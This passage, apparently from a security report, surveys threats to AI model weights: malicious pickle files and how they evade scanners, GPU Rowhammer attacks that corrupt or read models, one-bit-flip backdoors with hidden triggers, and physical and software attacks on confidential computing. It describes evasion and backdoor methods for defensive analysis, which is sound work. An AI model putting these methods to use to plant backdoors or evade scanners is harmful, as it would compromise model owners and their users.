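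The true number of malicious files is probably higher than ModelShield's count. To check what ModelShield had missed, Ali and Case ran four other scanners on 10,000 of the models and inspected every file that any of them flagged. They found eight malicious files, five of which ModelShield had detected. Eight files in 10,000 models suggests a rate of one in 1,250, but with so few cases the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

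Ali and Case report that an earlier scan with a tool called MalHug found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 on Hugging Face, or about one in 7,700. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) reports that MalHug also found nine malicious scripts for loading datasets. The higher rates in 2026 don't prove that the problem has grown, because MalHug analysed suspicious code without running it and the two projects may have counted different things as malicious.

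All of these rates count an obscure upload the same as a famous model. Someone who downloads only from established publishers probably faces a much lower risk, unless an attacker takes over a publisher's account.

### How many models still use pickle

Pickle is becoming less common among new models, but many popular repositories still use it. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of the repositories, or 9.3%. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

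Older figures are much higher. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate that 80% of openly available models used pickle in 2023. It also reports that monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. *PickleBall* (2025) tracked popular Hugging Face repositories up to the same month and found that those offering only safer formats had far fewer downloads than those containing pickle.

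The 80% figure covers models of all ages and the 9.3% figure only popular new repositories, so comparing them does not show how the share changed over three years. People also continue to download old models. The download figures may overstate the use of pickle, because many repositories offer the same model in both pickle and safetensors, and someone who downloads from one of them may never open the pickle file. Even so, a company that banned pickle entirely would have to convert some widely used models or do without them.

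### What scanners miss

Hugging Face and many companies rely on scanners to make pickle files safer. Most scanners read a file without running it and look for functions on a list of dangerous ones. Ali and Case compared four of these scanners with ModelShield on two sets of models. The first set was the 41 malicious models ModelShield had found on Hugging Face. The second was 84 malicious and 252 harmless models from *PickleBall*.

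| Scanner | Found among the 41 | Found among the 84 | Harmless models wrongly flagged, out of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 (29%) | 75 (89%) | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 (56%) | 79 (94%) | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 (80%) | 2 (2%) | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 (93%) | 82 (98%) | 91 |
| ModelShield | 41 | 47 (56%) | 0 |

The first set consists of models that ModelShield had detected, so its perfect score there is not evidence of its accuracy. On the second set, it missed 37 of the 84 models. Sixteen of the missed models only printed a message, and others needed Windows or contained errors that stopped them from working. Whether a model that prints "hello" is malicious depends on the definition, but a model that can print a message when loaded could also have run harmful code.

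The results for the other scanners differ too much between the two sets to give a single detection rate. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, found 94% of one set and 56% of the other. One reason is that attackers can test a file against the public scanners before they upload it. They can swap a listed function for an unlisted one with the same effect, or pack the file in a way that the scanner cannot open but the machine-learning software can. Ali and Case tried ten ways of packaging a malicious file, most of which other researchers had published. The best of the four conventional scanners, ModelAudit, recognised five. The Qwen2 impostor used one of these methods, the first case outside a laboratory that Ali and Case knew of.

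Qin and colleagues found another gap in how some scanners detect malicious pickle files. Pickle files can refer to a function by a number, which Python looks up in a table. A malicious file can first change the table so that a harmless-looking number refers to a dangerous function. ModelScan missed every example of this attack and Fickling could not process the files, but PickleScan flagged all of them.

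False alarms may be an even greater problem in daily use. In the check of 10,000 models, the four conventional scanners together flagged 565 files, of which 557 were harmless. A security team would have had to examine about 70 harmless files for each malicious one. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, or 25%, including all 21 files in their sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". Of the 9,544 pickle-based files, 685 had no valid scan result on Hugging Face. The presence or absence of a warning label there is therefore weak evidence of whether a file is dangerous.

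Newer tools do better in their makers' tests. DITTO, Qin and colleagues' scanner, traces what a pickle file would do without running the dangerous steps, and judges whether those steps make sense for a model. It caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. But they built the benchmark themselves and included the attack they had discovered, so other attackers' files may be harder to detect.

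Disguising a malicious file is less likely to fool ModelShield, because the code must eventually do something. ModelShield caught all 29 variants in a test of known evasion tricks. However, malicious code can delay its actions or first check what kind of machine it is on, as in documented attacks mentioned in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*. ModelShield also limits each file to 5 GB and each run to five minutes. At its average speed of about 18 seconds per model, one copy would need roughly a year and a half to scan the 2.7 million models that *PickleFuzzer* says Hugging Face held in April 2026. Twenty copies could do it in a month, so cost is not a serious obstacle for a large repository.

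Software can refuse to run any function that a model doesn't need, rather than judging whether the file is malicious. *PickleBall* works out which functions each machine-learning library requires and blocks the rest. In tests, it blocked all 84 malicious models but also 51 of the 252 harmless ones. Owners who control the format can avoid most of this trouble by converting models to safetensors on an isolated machine.

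### Reused account names and exposed buckets

Account names in public repositories can cause the same problem as bucket names. Software usually fetches a model by the publisher's account name and the model's name. If a publisher abandons an account and the repository lets somebody else register the name, the same request may fetch the new owner's file. Nothing has changed on the user's side, so the user may not notice. Users can protect themselves by keeping their own copy of any model they depend on, or by checking each download against a hash recorded earlier.

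Some exposures happen because a bucket or link is open to anyone, so no attack on the service is needed. The best-known example in AI is Microsoft's exposure of 38 TB of data in 2023, about 270 times the size of the 140 GB model. Ben-Sasson and Riancho list it among Wiz's earlier findings. According to a summary in Wiz's *IngressNightmare*, the data included more than 30,000 internal Microsoft Teams messages and was exposed by a single misconfigured SAS token in a public code repository.

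A SAS token is Microsoft's version of a presigned link, so anyone who found it could use it without a password. One large exposure does not show how common such mistakes are, and neither do the scans described above, which covered models published on purpose, not private buckets left open by accident. An owner who checks only whether its buckets are marked "public" could miss this kind of exposure, because a link can give outsiders access to the contents of a private bucket.

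## Laboratory attacks that alter or read a model in GPU memory

An attacker who can run an ordinary program on the same GPU as a model may be able to change the copy in GPU memory without permission to write to it, even if the model's stored files are intact and correctly signed. This technique, called Rowhammer, had worked against computers' main memory for about a decade before Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) used it on a separate graphics card in *GPUHammer*.

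### How Rowhammer flips a bit

GPU memory is a form of DRAM, which stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. The cells are arranged in rows, and the chip has to open a whole row to read any part of it. Each time it does so, a little charge leaks from the neighbouring rows. The chip makes up for this by regularly refreshing every row, which happens every 23 milliseconds on the NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of memory. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads only its own data, but it opens the same row so many times between two refreshes that a bit in a nearby row flips.

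On the A6000, Lin and colleagues had to open a row at least 12,300 times between refreshes to flip a bit. They also had to get past a defence in the memory chips that detects rows opened unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. The defence could track only 16 rows at a time in each bank, a section of a memory chip, so they opened 24 rows in turn, most of them decoys. They could then open each row about 16,000 times between refreshes, which was just enough. After hammering each of four banks for 30 hours, they had found eight bits that would flip.

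An attacker can influence what is stored in weak cells, but cannot choose which cells are weak. In the tests, the attacking program found a weak cell in its own memory and released that piece of memory just before the victim's program loaded a model. The victim used a common memory manager that immediately reuses memory another program has released, so part of the model ended up in the weak cell.

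### Why one bit can ruin a model

A 16-bit number of the usual kind has one bit for its sign, five for its exponent and ten for its fraction. For most positive numbers, the value is

(1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 15)

The number 0.5 has an exponent of 14 and a fraction of zero. The table shows what happens when one of its bits flips.

| | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
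| Original | 0 | 01110 (14) | 0000000000 | 2^−1 = 0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit flipped | 0 | 11110 (30) | 0000000000 | 2^15 = 32,768 |
| Lowest fraction bit flipped | 0 | 01110 (14) | 0000000001 | About 0.5005 |

Flipping the lowest fraction bit has almost no effect, but flipping the highest exponent bit makes the weight 65,536 times larger. The result is then far larger than the other numbers the model adds to it, and the error spreads through the later layers.

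Lin and colleagues tried four of their flips on five image classifiers. Two of the flips hit the highest exponent bit, and one of these cut the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, from 80.3% to 0.08%. The test has 1,000 categories, so random guessing would score 0.1%. The other two flips hit the fraction and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

These are the worst results from 50 attempts on each model, with the model in a slightly different place in memory each time. But with one of the exponent flips, eight attempts were enough to cut the models' accuracy by more than 99% on average.

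This is a crude form of sabotage, because the owner would soon notice a classifier that is nearly always wrong, and restarting it would load a clean copy of the weights. An attack that reads the model, or changes it without affecting its accuracy, is more serious.

### From one flipped bit to all of the memory

Three papers in 2026 describe Rowhammer attacks that corrupt page tables, the lists that control which parts of memory each program can use. NVIDIA GPUs keep these tables in the same memory as the programs' data. If a flipped bit makes an entry in the attacker's table point to another page table, the attacker can rewrite that second table and gain access to all of the GPU's memory, including other programs' models.

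GDDRHammer, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, hammers the rows on both sides of its target. The later paper *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GDDRHammer causes about 95 bit flips per bank on the A6000, compared with two for GPUHammer. GeForge, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, corrupts the page directory, which lists where the page tables are. In *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier quotes GeForge's results as 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an A6000.

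Both attacks went on to read and change the host machine's main memory, but only when the IOMMU was switched off. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach. It is commonly off by default on Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, according to *GPUThor*.

The third attack, described in *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), also worked with the IOMMU on. It used the small area of main memory that a GPU must share with its driver, the software that controls the GPU. The driver did not check the length stated in each message there, so a false length made it overwrite some of its own data. The attacker used this to gain "root" access, which is full control of the operating system. The attack assumes the attacker has already learned certain memory addresses by other means. It worked on driver versions 545.23.08 to 580.95.05.

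Lin and colleagues also read language models from GPU memory. They tested models with about 7 billion parameters from four public families, and copying a complete model took about a minute and a half. By comparing simple statistics for each layer, they could tell which public model a customised version came from. They did not rebuild a working model from the copied data, but doing so would probably not be a major obstacle because common software lays out the weights in a regular way. A thief would still have to get the data past any egress limit.

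An attacker with this access can also sabotage a model without changing its weights. Lin and colleagues changed a single instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, while it was in GPU memory. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. Regularly hashing the weights in GPU memory would detect a GPUHammer attack but not this one.

Chris Lin of the University of Toronto is the first author of GPUHammer, GPUBreach and GPUThor. GDDRHammer and GeForge came from other groups, so the basic finding about the A6000 does not depend on one laboratory. The evidence for the full GPUBreach attack comes from a single team, and the conference's reviewers noted that the team had demonstrated it from start to finish on only one GPU.

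### Backdoors made with a single flip

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by flipping a bit. Rakin, He and Fan (2019) proposed flipping selected bits of an image classifier and generating a matching trigger in *TBT*. Early methods needed several flips at once, which is hard to achieve with Rowhammer.

OneFlip, which Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, needs to flip only one bit. The attacker first looks for a weight that could change greatly without affecting the answers to normal inputs, then designs a trigger, such as a faint pattern in a picture, that makes the altered weight affect the answer. In conference slides, Li reports "near-perfect" success and almost no loss of accuracy on four image datasets. A similar attack, SOLEFLIP, succeeded 98.9% of the time on average and up to 99.9%, according to *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit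 Flip*.

The attacker has to know the model's weights to choose which one to alter and design the trigger. This is easy if the victim runs a public model, but the attacker would have to steal a private one first. Researchers are trying to remove this requirement, for example in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026). The chosen bit must also land in a weak cell that flips in the right direction. GPUHammer found only eight weak cells in four banks, so an attacker would have few locations to choose from.

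OneFlip attacks main memory, so it is only indirect evidence about GPUs. But an attacker with GPUBreach's access would not need to keep the number of changes so small. They could write new values anywhere in GPU memory, so they could probably make the roughly 86,000 changes in Zeng and colleagues' backdoor directly. None of the GPU papers tested this.

### What error-correcting memory stops

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits that let the hardware detect and correct flipped bits. Tests in *GPUThor* indicate that the A6000 stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets it correct one flipped bit in that group and detect two. Before GPUThor, this was enough to stop every known Rowhammer attack on GPUs.

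ECC takes up 6.25% of the A6000's memory, or 3 GB, and Lin and colleagues found that it slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10%. Some hosts therefore leave it off. The GPUBreach team found two cloud providers that offered A6000 or A4000 cards with ECC disabled by default.

GPUThor defeats ECC by producing far more flips than earlier attacks. It opens the rows next to the target several times more often than the decoy rows, while earlier attacks opened both equally often. With ECC off, it caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four GPU models, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With that many flips, two or three sometimes fall within the same 16 bytes.

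Error-correction hardware can process three flipped bits as a single error and "correct" a fourth bit that was not wrong, so the program continues with bad data. The hardware detects two flips, but the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds before it stops the program, and the attacker can use the corrupted page table in that time.

Lin and colleagues hammered four banks of an A6000 with ECC on. They found 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one that it did not detect. They gained root access with both kinds of error. Preparation took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes. Finding only one undetected error in four banks suggests that these errors, the most dangerous kind, are rare on this card.

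| Attack | What the attacker gained | ECC | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | Ruined the accuracy of another program's model | Off | Makes no difference |
| GDDRHammer and GeForge | Access to all GPU memory and the host's main memory | Off | Off |
| GPUBreach | Access to all GPU memory and control of the host | Off | On |
| GPUThor, using a missed error | Control of the host | On | On |
| GPUThor, using detected errors | Control of the host | On | Off |

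The GPUThor team tested its attack with ECC enabled only on its own A6000. The other three cards were in a cloud whose provider did not let customers turn ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) is therefore wrong to report that the attack took over the host with ECC enabled on any of the four cards.

ECC can also make an outage easier to cause. When the A6000 detects an error it cannot correct, every program on the card stops until somebody resets the card. GPUThor caused about one such error an hour, and the paper estimates that continuous hammering would make a cloud machine unavailable 22.7% of the time. A hospital would still be better off with ECC, since a diagnostic model that stops is usually safer than one that gives wrong answers.

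### Which cards are vulnerable

All the successful attacks were on cards with GDDR6, a type of memory common in workstations and cheaper cloud machines. The largest data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips.

| Card | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Flips in all five papers |
| RTX A4000, A4500 and A5000 | GDDR6 | Flips with GPUThor |
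| RTX 3060 | GDDR6 | Flips with GeForge |
| RTX 3080 (laptop) | GDDR6 | None with GPUHammer or GPUThor |
| A10, L4, L40 and RTX workstation cards of the newer Ada generation | GDDR6 | None with GPUThor |
| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | None with GPUThor |
| A30 | HBM2 | None with GPUThor |
| A100 | HBM2e | None with GPUHammer |

The failed attacks on HBM are encouraging, but there were only two. The A100 test used the much weaker GPUHammer method on four banks. The A30 test used GPUThor but covered only 1 GB of memory. Lin and colleagues note that researchers with specialised test equipment have flipped bits in HBM2 chips by opening a row about 20,000 times, so HBM is not immune to Rowhammer in principle. The A30 and A100 may have better built-in defences than the A6000, or may need a different hammering pattern.

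Newer data-centre GPUs such as the H100 use HBM3, which has error correction inside the memory chips. This should correct isolated bit flips, but could also hide them from researchers. GPUThor argues that a similar attack would still work on server GPUs if someone could flip three bits close together, but it does not demonstrate such flips. The developer of a frontier model on H100s is therefore less exposed to these attacks than a small company running a 35 GB model on a rented A6000.

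### Whether cloud customers share a GPU

An attacker usually has to be using the same GPU as another customer to steal or alter that customer's model with these methods. Someone who rents a whole GPU does not share it with other customers. Sharing is more common in services that divide a GPU between many small jobs. Google's Kubernetes service, for example, lets programs take turns on one GPU. Other scheduling software gives each program turns of 250 milliseconds by default. Lin and colleagues calculate that this is long enough for several rounds of hammering. The programs taking turns often belong to the same customer, and none of the papers estimates how often different customers share a GPU.

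NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature makes sharing a card safer by splitting its memory so that two customers' data are never in the same bank. This prevents GPUHammer's attack on another customer's model weights, but GPUBreach lists the feature's effect on its own attack as "unknown".

Renting a whole GPU does not protect a model if the owner's own software is malicious. A pickle file from a public repository could carry the attack. As with the container escapes that Wiz found, the danger to other customers would then depend on whether the host gives each customer a separate virtual machine. For this attack, each virtual machine would also need its own GPU and driver.

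The researchers tested their attacks on their own GPUs or on rented cloud machines, and none of the papers reports an attack on a real customer.

### How NVIDIA and the cloud providers responded

The Toronto team told NVIDIA about GPUHammer in January 2025, and later told AWS, Microsoft and Google. That July, NVIDIA advised making sure ECC was on, as TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports. When the researchers reported GPUBreach in November 2025, NVIDIA replied that it might update its notice, and Google paid them a $600 bounty.

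The researchers reported GPUThor on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA published new guidance on 21 August. According to a summary by OSG (2026), which runs a shared computing pool for researchers, ECC alone is no longer a complete defence. NVIDIA now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, watching for unusual numbers of memory errors, reviewing how customers share GPUs, and choosing data-centre products where security matters most. It says that a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the takeover of the host. That is consistent with the attack in which ECC detected the errors, but GPUThor gained root access with the IOMMU on through an error that ECC missed.

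A new driver could stop GPUBreach from reaching the host by checking the length of messages from the GPU. It would not prevent the bit flips or protect other models on the card. For that, Lin and colleagues recommend stronger error correction or memory that counts how often each row is opened, both of which require new hardware.

Customers cannot always follow even the current advice. GPUThor reports that ECC could not be turned on for its rented A4000, A4500 and A5000 cards, and that the provider was notified. A model owner who rents a GDDR6 card should therefore ask the host whether ECC and the IOMMU are on, and whether anyone else can run programs on the same GPU.

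## Tests of hardware that hides a model from its host

Renting a whole GPU keeps other customers away from a model in memory, but the host still controls the machine. Confidential computing, the main technical defence against a host the owner does not trust, runs the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a TEE separates three roles: the cloud provider runs the chip, the manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data.

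Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine, while Intel's older SGX protects only part of a program. NVIDIA's Confidential Computing mode, introduced with the H100 generation, extends the protection to the GPU, but it works only with a protected virtual machine on the main processor.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

An owner who wanted to run the 140 GB model this way would go through five steps:

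1. The owner encrypts the weights on its own computer, keeps the key in a key service that it controls, and uploads the encrypted file.
2. The host starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with a temporary key that the host's software never receives. It also records a hash of the software the machine started with, called the launch measurement.
3. The processor and the GPU each produce an attestation, a signed statement of which hardware and software they are running.
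4. The owner's key service checks both statements. The signatures must lead back to the chip makers, and the hashes must match versions that the owner has approved. If they do, the service sends the key to the virtual machine over an encrypted connection.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory. It encrypts them again for the trip across the PCIe connection, and the GPU decrypts them into a region of its own memory that a firewall closes to the host.

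*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces how the GPU proves its identity. NVIDIA burns a secret key into each chip during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it combines this key with hashes of its firmware (the software built into the device) to create a second key, which it uses to sign the attestation. The attestation contains 64 records with hashes of firmware and settings, and the checking software compares them with reference values from NVIDIA.

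Gu and colleagues also write that the weights must be unencrypted in GPU memory because the GPU computes with them. They agree with Jain and colleagues rather than with Asad and Grunseid. The weights there depend on access control for protection. The bit-flip attacks defeated access control, but they did so on workstation cards that have no confidential mode.

### What the owner still has to trust

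Confidential computing is meant to remove the need to trust the host's software, including the hypervisor, which divides a physical machine into virtual ones. The model's owner must still trust NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD to have designed their chips well and kept their signing keys secret. The GPU check also relies on NVIDIA's online services to supply the reference values and report which certificates NVIDIA has revoked.

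A TEE does not reduce the need to secure the owner's own software. It protects whatever runs inside it, including a serving program with a security flaw or a pickle file that sends the weights elsewhere.

Confidential computing also does not prevent loss, since a host can switch the machine off or delete the encrypted file. NVIDIA's threat model, the list of attacks the design is supposed to withstand, excludes interruptions of service and attacks that open the chip's package to probe the memory inside. Gu and colleagues consider these physical attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

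### An independent look at NVIDIA's design

Gu and colleagues, of IBM and Ohio State University, examined the confidential mode on a server with H100 GPUs and AMD processors. NVIDIA publishes only part of the driver's source code and no full specification, so the researchers modified the open parts of the driver to record its messages and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents and talks. One NVIDIA talk and the patents assign attestation to different security processors on the GPU.

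The first test of the firewall was to read the whole 16 MB window through which a host normally controls the GPU. About 4.2 million fields were read, and 7.94% returned a value in ordinary mode, compared with only 0.02% in confidential mode. That left 1,042 readable fields, and no public document explains what they are for.

They then looked at what the host could learn or change as data travelled between the virtual machine and the GPU.

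| What travels | What Gu and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | The contents are encrypted, but the host can read the headers and alter queue positions, which might let it repeat, reorder or skip commands |
| Memory transfers through that processor | The contents are encrypted, but timing can hint at their size |
| Reports of memory errors | The contents are encrypted, but the host can see when an error occurs |
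| Data in address space shared by processor and GPU | Some queue data and completion signals are unprotected, though signatures may still block altered commands |
| Commands to wipe GPU memory | They are signed but readable, and the completion signals are unprotected |
| Users' own data, including model weights | Unknown, because NVIDIA's software for this path is closed |

None of these leaks exposed any weights. The unprotected signals that mark a memory wipe as complete are probably the most relevant to a model owner, because a false signal might lead the driver to treat data as erased when it was still on the GPU. Gu and colleagues did not demonstrate such an attack. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

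The only path they could not assess is the one the weights take. They reason that the weights must be encrypted there, but call this speculation. Asad and Grunseid provide some indirect support from newer GPUs. While a program copied 8.25 GiB of data back from the GPU, they counted 17,505 decryption operations covering 8.44 GiB. The software decrypted about as much data as it received, so the data presumably arrived encrypted. This doesn't show that NVIDIA implemented the encryption correctly.

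The tests also covered only one GPU at a time, because that server's confidential mode did not support several together. Gu and colleagues therefore could not test the further encrypted connections that a large model spread over eight GPUs depends on.

### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid tested how protection affects the speed of NVIDIA's B200, a GPU of the Blackwell generation that followed the H100. They ran each workload with and without protection on the same machine, which had Intel processors and eight GPUs, and measured speed in tokens generated per second.

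| Workload | Without protection | With protection | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one GPU, standard software | 11,137 | 6,805 | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, one GPU, tuned software | Not given | Not given | Under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, four GPUs, tuned software | 2,458 | 2,420 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight GPUs, tuned software | 2,582 | 2,510 | 2.8% |
| The same, with answers of only 256 tokens | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14% |

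An owner who needed 100 GPUs without protection would need about 103 if protection reduced throughput by 3%, and about 164 if it reduced throughput by 39%. Whether confidential computing is affordable therefore depends largely on tuning.

The large loss came mainly from the GPU waiting. Serving software normally collects each finished token from the GPU while the GPU computes the next. In confidential mode, the GPU had to wait for this collection, so it was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%. Each command to the GPU also took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. Asad and Grunseid moved the collection to a separate worker and used a standard feature that bundles many commands into one.

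The first two rows of the table describe different models, so they are not a true before-and-after comparison. But the improvement seems real, because Asad and Grunseid also report that their changes cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the speed without protection. The changes were not yet standard in common serving software, so a team that installs an ordinary version could still lose more than a third of its speed.

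With several GPUs, part of the slowdown remains after tuning because the hardware has to encrypt the traffic between them. This matters more in training, where GPUs exchange data constantly. Training on eight GPUs took 11 to 13% longer with 16-bit numbers, and 24% longer in a test with 8-bit numbers.

Loading a model also takes longer. Asad and Grunseid measured between 3.5 and 10 GB a second across the encrypted PCIe connection in different tests, compared with 51.6 GB a second without encryption. At those speeds, the 140 GB model would take 14 to 40 seconds to load instead of about three. The delay is minor because a server loads its weights only when it starts.

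Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an obvious interest in low figures, though they report the bad results as well. Jain and colleagues give a delay of roughly 10 to 20% as one reason most companies serve their models without this protection. The benchmark left out the time needed for attestation and for starting the virtual machine, and it covered only one physical machine. Confidential mode blocks the fast route by which GPUs in different machines exchange data, so the slowdown could be greater for a model too large for one server.

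### How TEE.fail forged an attestation

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the attestation in step 4. They placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between a server's processor and one of its memory modules, where it could record everything that passed between them (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026). The equipment, bought second-hand, cost under $1,000 in total. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

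The recorded data was encrypted, but the encryption was deterministic. The scrambled value depends only on the key, the address and the data:

scrambled value = E(key, address, data)

If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the same scrambled value appears twice, and an observer can recognise it without being able to decrypt it. Mixing in a number that changed with every write would hide the repetition. Chuang and colleagues describe the design as a step back from Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers, which could encrypt only 512 MB of memory. The makers gave up the stronger guarantees so that they could protect up to 1 TB on a server.

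Repetition in the scrambled values is enough to reveal a signing key. To sign a statement, the processor uses a secret number, which it reads in short groups of bits. For each group, it looks up an entry in a small table of precomputed values. Anyone can calculate the table's contents, so the researchers could match its entries to the scrambled values they had recorded. They then saw which entry the processor read for each group, and so learned the group's bits. If each group had four bits, for example, the table would have 16 entries, and 64 lookups would reveal a 256-bit number.

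The researchers used this method to extract an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation, on a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. On AMD's newest processors, they recovered keys that an ordinary encryption program was using inside a protected virtual machine, rather than AMD's attestation keys. The danger to a model comes from the stolen keys. Its weights are probably too varied to read directly with this method, which Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes as building a dictionary of "low entropy data", meaning data with few possible values.

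With the Intel key, the researchers could sign any statement on any processor. They ran a chat program for a language model without protection and passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a genuine statement from a GPU in a different computer. An owner's key service that relied on these checks would have sent the decryption key to an unprotected machine.

The other demonstrations targeted cryptocurrency services, which run on strangers' machines and use TEEs that are supposed to spare users from having to trust the operators. Nobody has shown the attack being used to steal a commercial AI model, and The Hacker News (2025) reported no sign of its use outside the laboratory.

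### Earlier and later attacks on the memory connection

WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, recorded encrypted traffic to target SGX on older servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail later extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and to TDX, which protects the virtual machines that a model would run in.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, also worked on DDR4 but interfered with memory access instead of only observing it. Its device, which cost $50 according to SecurityWeek, made two addresses point to the same memory location. According to Intel, this let the attacker read and write SGX-protected memory. The researchers expected that a more advanced device could do something similar on DDR5.

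*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this. The device it describes, disclosed in September 2026, contains $159 worth of parts, runs at the memory's full speed and takes minutes to install. It makes the memory discard selected writes without the processor detecting it. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, and the processor can't check whether it is the latest version.

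| Attack | Memory | What the device does | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Records encrypted traffic | SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Reading and changing memory protected by SGX |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Records encrypted traffic | Intel attestation keys, which also break TDX |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Discards writes | Control of TDX machines and forged attestations |

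In the attack on TDX, Intel's trusted firmware tries to fill a new page table with empty entries. The device discards those writes, leaving in place entries that the attacker prepared earlier. The attacker's virtual machine can then reach any physical address in main memory.

De Meulemeester and colleagues used this access to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor copy its memory unencrypted. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working, and they restored the original data afterwards so that the victim noticed nothing. They also used the access to give a malicious virtual machine the launch measurement of a trusted one, so that it passed attestation. This second method threatens a stored model more directly, because the owner's key service would accept the attacker's program as the owner's.

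The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the attacks on a victim's memory worked only in TDX's default mode. An optional, stricter mode blocks these attacks, so an owner should ask for it, even though it does not prevent the forged measurement.

### When the host owns the building

Intel and AMD do not treat these attacks as failures of their products. After TEE.fail, Intel repeated that such physical attacks were out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no countermeasures. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, an update cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory. A complete fix will therefore require new chips.

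The makers' position is consistent with their technical documents, but it leaves a gap in protection for anyone who bought the technology to guard against the host. In a third-party data centre, the host decides who may open a server, so a malicious host has the physical access that the makers' promise excludes. SecurityWeek's report on Battering RAM lists rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians and law enforcement as possible attackers, along with anyone who can tamper with memory modules before delivery.

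Confidential computing is still a real obstacle to attackers who cannot touch the machine, such as an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor or a host's administrator working from another city. To steal the model, the host would have to send someone to the server with a device, which is riskier than copying memory from a desk. How likely such an attack is depends on the host's controls on entry.

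An attacker may not need to visit the owner's server. A key stolen from one Intel machine can be used to sign false statements for any other, so the attacker could buy a server and attack it at home. They would still need a copy of the encrypted weights and a way to reach the owner's key service.

The key service can counter this by accepting only processors on a list of those known to be in secure buildings. Chuang and colleagues report that several cryptocurrency projects are introducing such lists, or other checks on a machine's location. An owner with a fixed set of rented servers could also use a list. It would keep out a stranger with a stolen key, but not a dishonest host, whose processors are on the list.

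### Software attacks and fixes in 2026

The argument that physical attacks are out of scope does not apply to attacks that use only software. SEV-SNP is designed to protect a virtual machine from a malicious hypervisor, and researchers defeated it using only software at least twice in 2026.

Tom's Hardware reports that ETH Zurich researchers disclosed Fabricked in April, an attack that exploited how AMD processors set up the Infinity Fabric, the internal network that carries data between the processor and memory. By misdirecting this traffic while the machine started, a malicious host could read and write protected memory and forge attestations, and the attack worked every time.

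*Mior*, published in September 2026, describes the second attack on the same network within five months. The host diverted the traffic of AMD's security processor to a device the attacker controlled. The security processor appeared to complete its checks, but the real table that records who owns each piece of memory was never set up. The host could again read the virtual machine's memory and forge attestations.

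*SKYFALL* exploits a shortcut AMD processors use to find recently used data. Privileged software on the host can use this to recover fragments of a protected virtual machine's data from inside the processor. A fragment containing an encryption key could be enough to expose a model, although the demonstration concerned the general state of the virtual machine, not a model.

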